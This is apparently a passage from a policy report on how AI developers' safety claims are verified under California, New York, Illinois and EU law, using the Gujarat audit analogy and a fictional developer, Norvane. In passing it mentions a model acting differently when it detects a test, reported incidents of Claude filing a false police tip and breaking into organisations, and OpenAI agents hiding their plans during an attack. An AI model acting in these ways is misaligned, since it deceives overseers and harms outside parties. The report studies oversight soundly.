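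Rechecks also deter less when an auditor files fewer reports. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten readings, each with a 20% chance of a repeat visit, would have had an 89% chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same recheck rate, an AI auditor who wrote two dishonest reports a year would have a 36% chance. Deterring dishonesty as effectively as the Gujarat scheme would require rechecking about two-thirds of AI audits, or many separate findings within each report.

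The repeat visits should also be unannounced. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. Norvane could similarly tighten its filters during an announced test, though an auditor could catch this by testing the public version through an ordinary customer account. N4 itself might also behave better if it detected a test, and this could happen even on a surprise visit.

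## What legal reporting duties add

Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly at the plants that the regulator was likely to punish. AI developers now have regulators too, and breaking a safety promise can cost them money. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union began enforcing its own rules for them in August 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

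### How a promise becomes enforceable

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) lets each company decide what its framework contains. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures it required. But the statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, so a company that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law.

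Norvane, the invented developer, published a system card that left out its cyberattack test results and falsely stated that outside experts had examined the final model. Under SB 53, it would have to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved by the day it released the model. Leaving out the cyberattack results would probably violate SB 53. Norvane might reply that its tests measured help for human hackers, since New York's similar law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

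The statement about the experts would be harder to defend. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An investigator would therefore want to know whether the person who approved the card knew that training had continued after the experts finished.

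The deadline also removes an excuse Google had in 2025, when no text specified how soon after releasing a model it had to publish the model card. SpaceXAI apparently launched Grok 4.5 without a card in July 2026, after SB 53 took effect. A missing card alone does not prove a violation, because a company may publish the required information in another form.

SB 53 also requires companies to say when they withhold information, which the Seoul commitments do not. A company may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

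Companies still write the promises that the state enforces, which weakens the reporting duties. A developer that replaces "will" with "may" in its framework lowers its legal risk as well as its score from SaferAI. New York may have slightly more power to reject an empty framework, because New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it.

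### Four sets of rules

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes it as a tool for demonstrating compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. Independent experts wrote the Code's three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, and they get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to EU Reporter (2025). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

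| | EU Code of Practice and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models; extra safety duties for models posing systemic risk, generally those trained with over 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds as California | Same thresholds as California |
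| What the public sees | A summary of the training content | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Framework; a report with each new model; a list of registered developers | Framework; a report with each new model; from 2028, an audit summary and redacted audit report |
| What only the regulator sees | Technical documentation, incident reports and answers to its questions | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Risk assessments; incident reports within 72 hours |
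| Who checks | The EU's AI Office, which can test models itself | The attorney general | A new office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general | An independent auditor each year from 2028, and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

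The Illinois column relies on summaries by lawyers and vendors, including Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and the duty to have a framework start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes nearly every major frontier developer. Only a handful of models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold today, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

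### Who can look behind the documents

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the four regulators. It can demand documents, get access to a model and order a company to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Rules in force since 10 August 2026 set out how companies must provide that access and how the European Commission selects independent experts to help. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces these rules.

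California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the companies write, but the disclosure rules don't entitle it to the test logs behind them. The attorney general can subpoena such records, but usually only after something has prompted an investigation. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), supports California's approach of trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting the government check their claims, but concludes that the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate them. One of the study's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

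Employees could supply some of the missing evidence. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and requires internal reporting channels, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes similar protections in Illinois, while New York's act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, staff and contractors can anonymously submit reports and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Employees can use such channels to report that a system card contradicts the test logs without going to a journalist.

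Outsiders have fewer options in the EU. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. A company that builds on another provider's model can file a formal complaint about that provider, but a university researcher who finds a contradiction in a system card cannot use either channel.

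Illinois is the only one of the four to require a regular independent audit. The auditor must report whether the developer complied with the law's section on frameworks and recommend improvements, according to DLA Piper (2026). Carahsoft adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The developer still hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Like the chemical industry's certificates, a favourable audit could show only that a company had followed a weak set of rules.

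An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits, after a delay to let the auditing industry grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires companies only to describe how they use third parties.

### Incidents that may not count

The state laws require companies to report a "critical safety incident", but they define it narrowly. New York's definition covers four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. METR lists essentially the same four kinds under SB 53.

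Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not qualify, and its break-ins at other organisations probably wouldn't either, because nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. OpenAI's agents tried to keep their plans secret, but a prosecutor would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore stay silent about most of 2026's known incidents without breaking these reporting rules. Singer and colleagues list better reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California still needs.

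### How much the penalties deter

The smallest company that California treats as a large developer has $500 million in annual revenue, so it takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. If it has a 10% chance of getting caught, a $1 million penalty makes a single lie unprofitable only when the lie is worth less than $100,000. Further violations and bad publicity would add to the cost, but the fine alone is a weak deterrent for a company deciding whether to delay a major release.

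The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million, which at the same odds would be enough to deter a lie worth up to €60 million. Orders to change or withdraw a product may matter more than fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that having to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

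### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal questions to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about 20 on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

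According to Nemko Digital, the safety questions cover what access companies give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. These are some of the main details missing from companies' public accounts of outside testing. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The requests do not imply that any recipient broke the law.

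The first prominent complaint that a developer had violated its own framework came in California in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. This remains an allegation, but the group could make it because OpenAI had published both its rules and the model's rating. Before January, the group could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a voluntary commitment.

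The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company but does not accuse it of violating SB 53 or any other specific law. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

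### Testing safety claims in a consumer court

States can also challenge a safety claim under ordinary consumer-protection law, which generally bars companies from misleading customers about their products. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, as Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported.

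The states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks. According to the complaints, the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. They want civil penalties and court orders to stop misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

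To win, a state has to compare what OpenAI told the public with how the product behaved and, in some claims, with what the company knew. For example, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, opens with a statement from OpenAI's web page for parents, followed by "Not so." Florida also alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. Nobody can confirm or refute that from a system card, but a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, and witnesses must testify under oath.

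Payments under consumer law can be much larger than under SB 53. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. But a settlement can end a case before anyone establishes whether a statement was false. Consumer law also works better for claims that customers relied on, such as a promise about parental controls, than for a technical statement about biological weapons that few customers have read.

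### Does anyone still need voluntary reports?

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French non-profit, compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. It found that EU requirements cover the topics of 80% of the questions, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the requirements. Together, these figures imply that about 46% of the whole questionnaire aligns at least partly. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), which reports the results, does not separate strong from partial alignment, so the share that closely matches EU law could be much smaller.

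The overlap supports the view that law makes voluntary reporting redundant. If Norvane must already give the AI Office accurate documents on its safety tests, a questionnaire that nobody verifies seems to add only paperwork. Ségerie and Salter conclude the opposite, arguing that companies can produce a Hiroshima report with little extra work by reusing the evidence they prepared for the EU, and that the report is public and lets readers compare companies internationally.

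The argument that voluntary reporting is redundant is strongest for severe risks at the largest developers. California already requires them to publish a framework and test results, and they could lose more by misleading a regulator than by misleading the OECD. The argument is weaker elsewhere, since most of the organisations that answered the questionnaire are too small or too far from the frontier to fall under the state laws. Much of the information that companies give the AI Office also never reaches the public. The state laws may not last, since President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking such legislation. In September 2026 he and the heads of several AI companies signed another voluntary accord instead, according to CBS News.

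The law may also make voluntary reports more trustworthy. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to the documents the act requires, so it appears to cover what a frontier developer tells the OECD about its tests for biological weapons risk. Cooley (2026) warns companies that they can be liable for misrepresentations in public and to regulators. If Norvane told the OECD that outsiders test every model but told the AI Office that they test only some, an official with both documents could see the contradiction. But the risk of liability may lead Norvane to give the OECD vaguer answers. The OECD could discourage this by asking companies which of their answers rest on evidence they have also given to a regulator.
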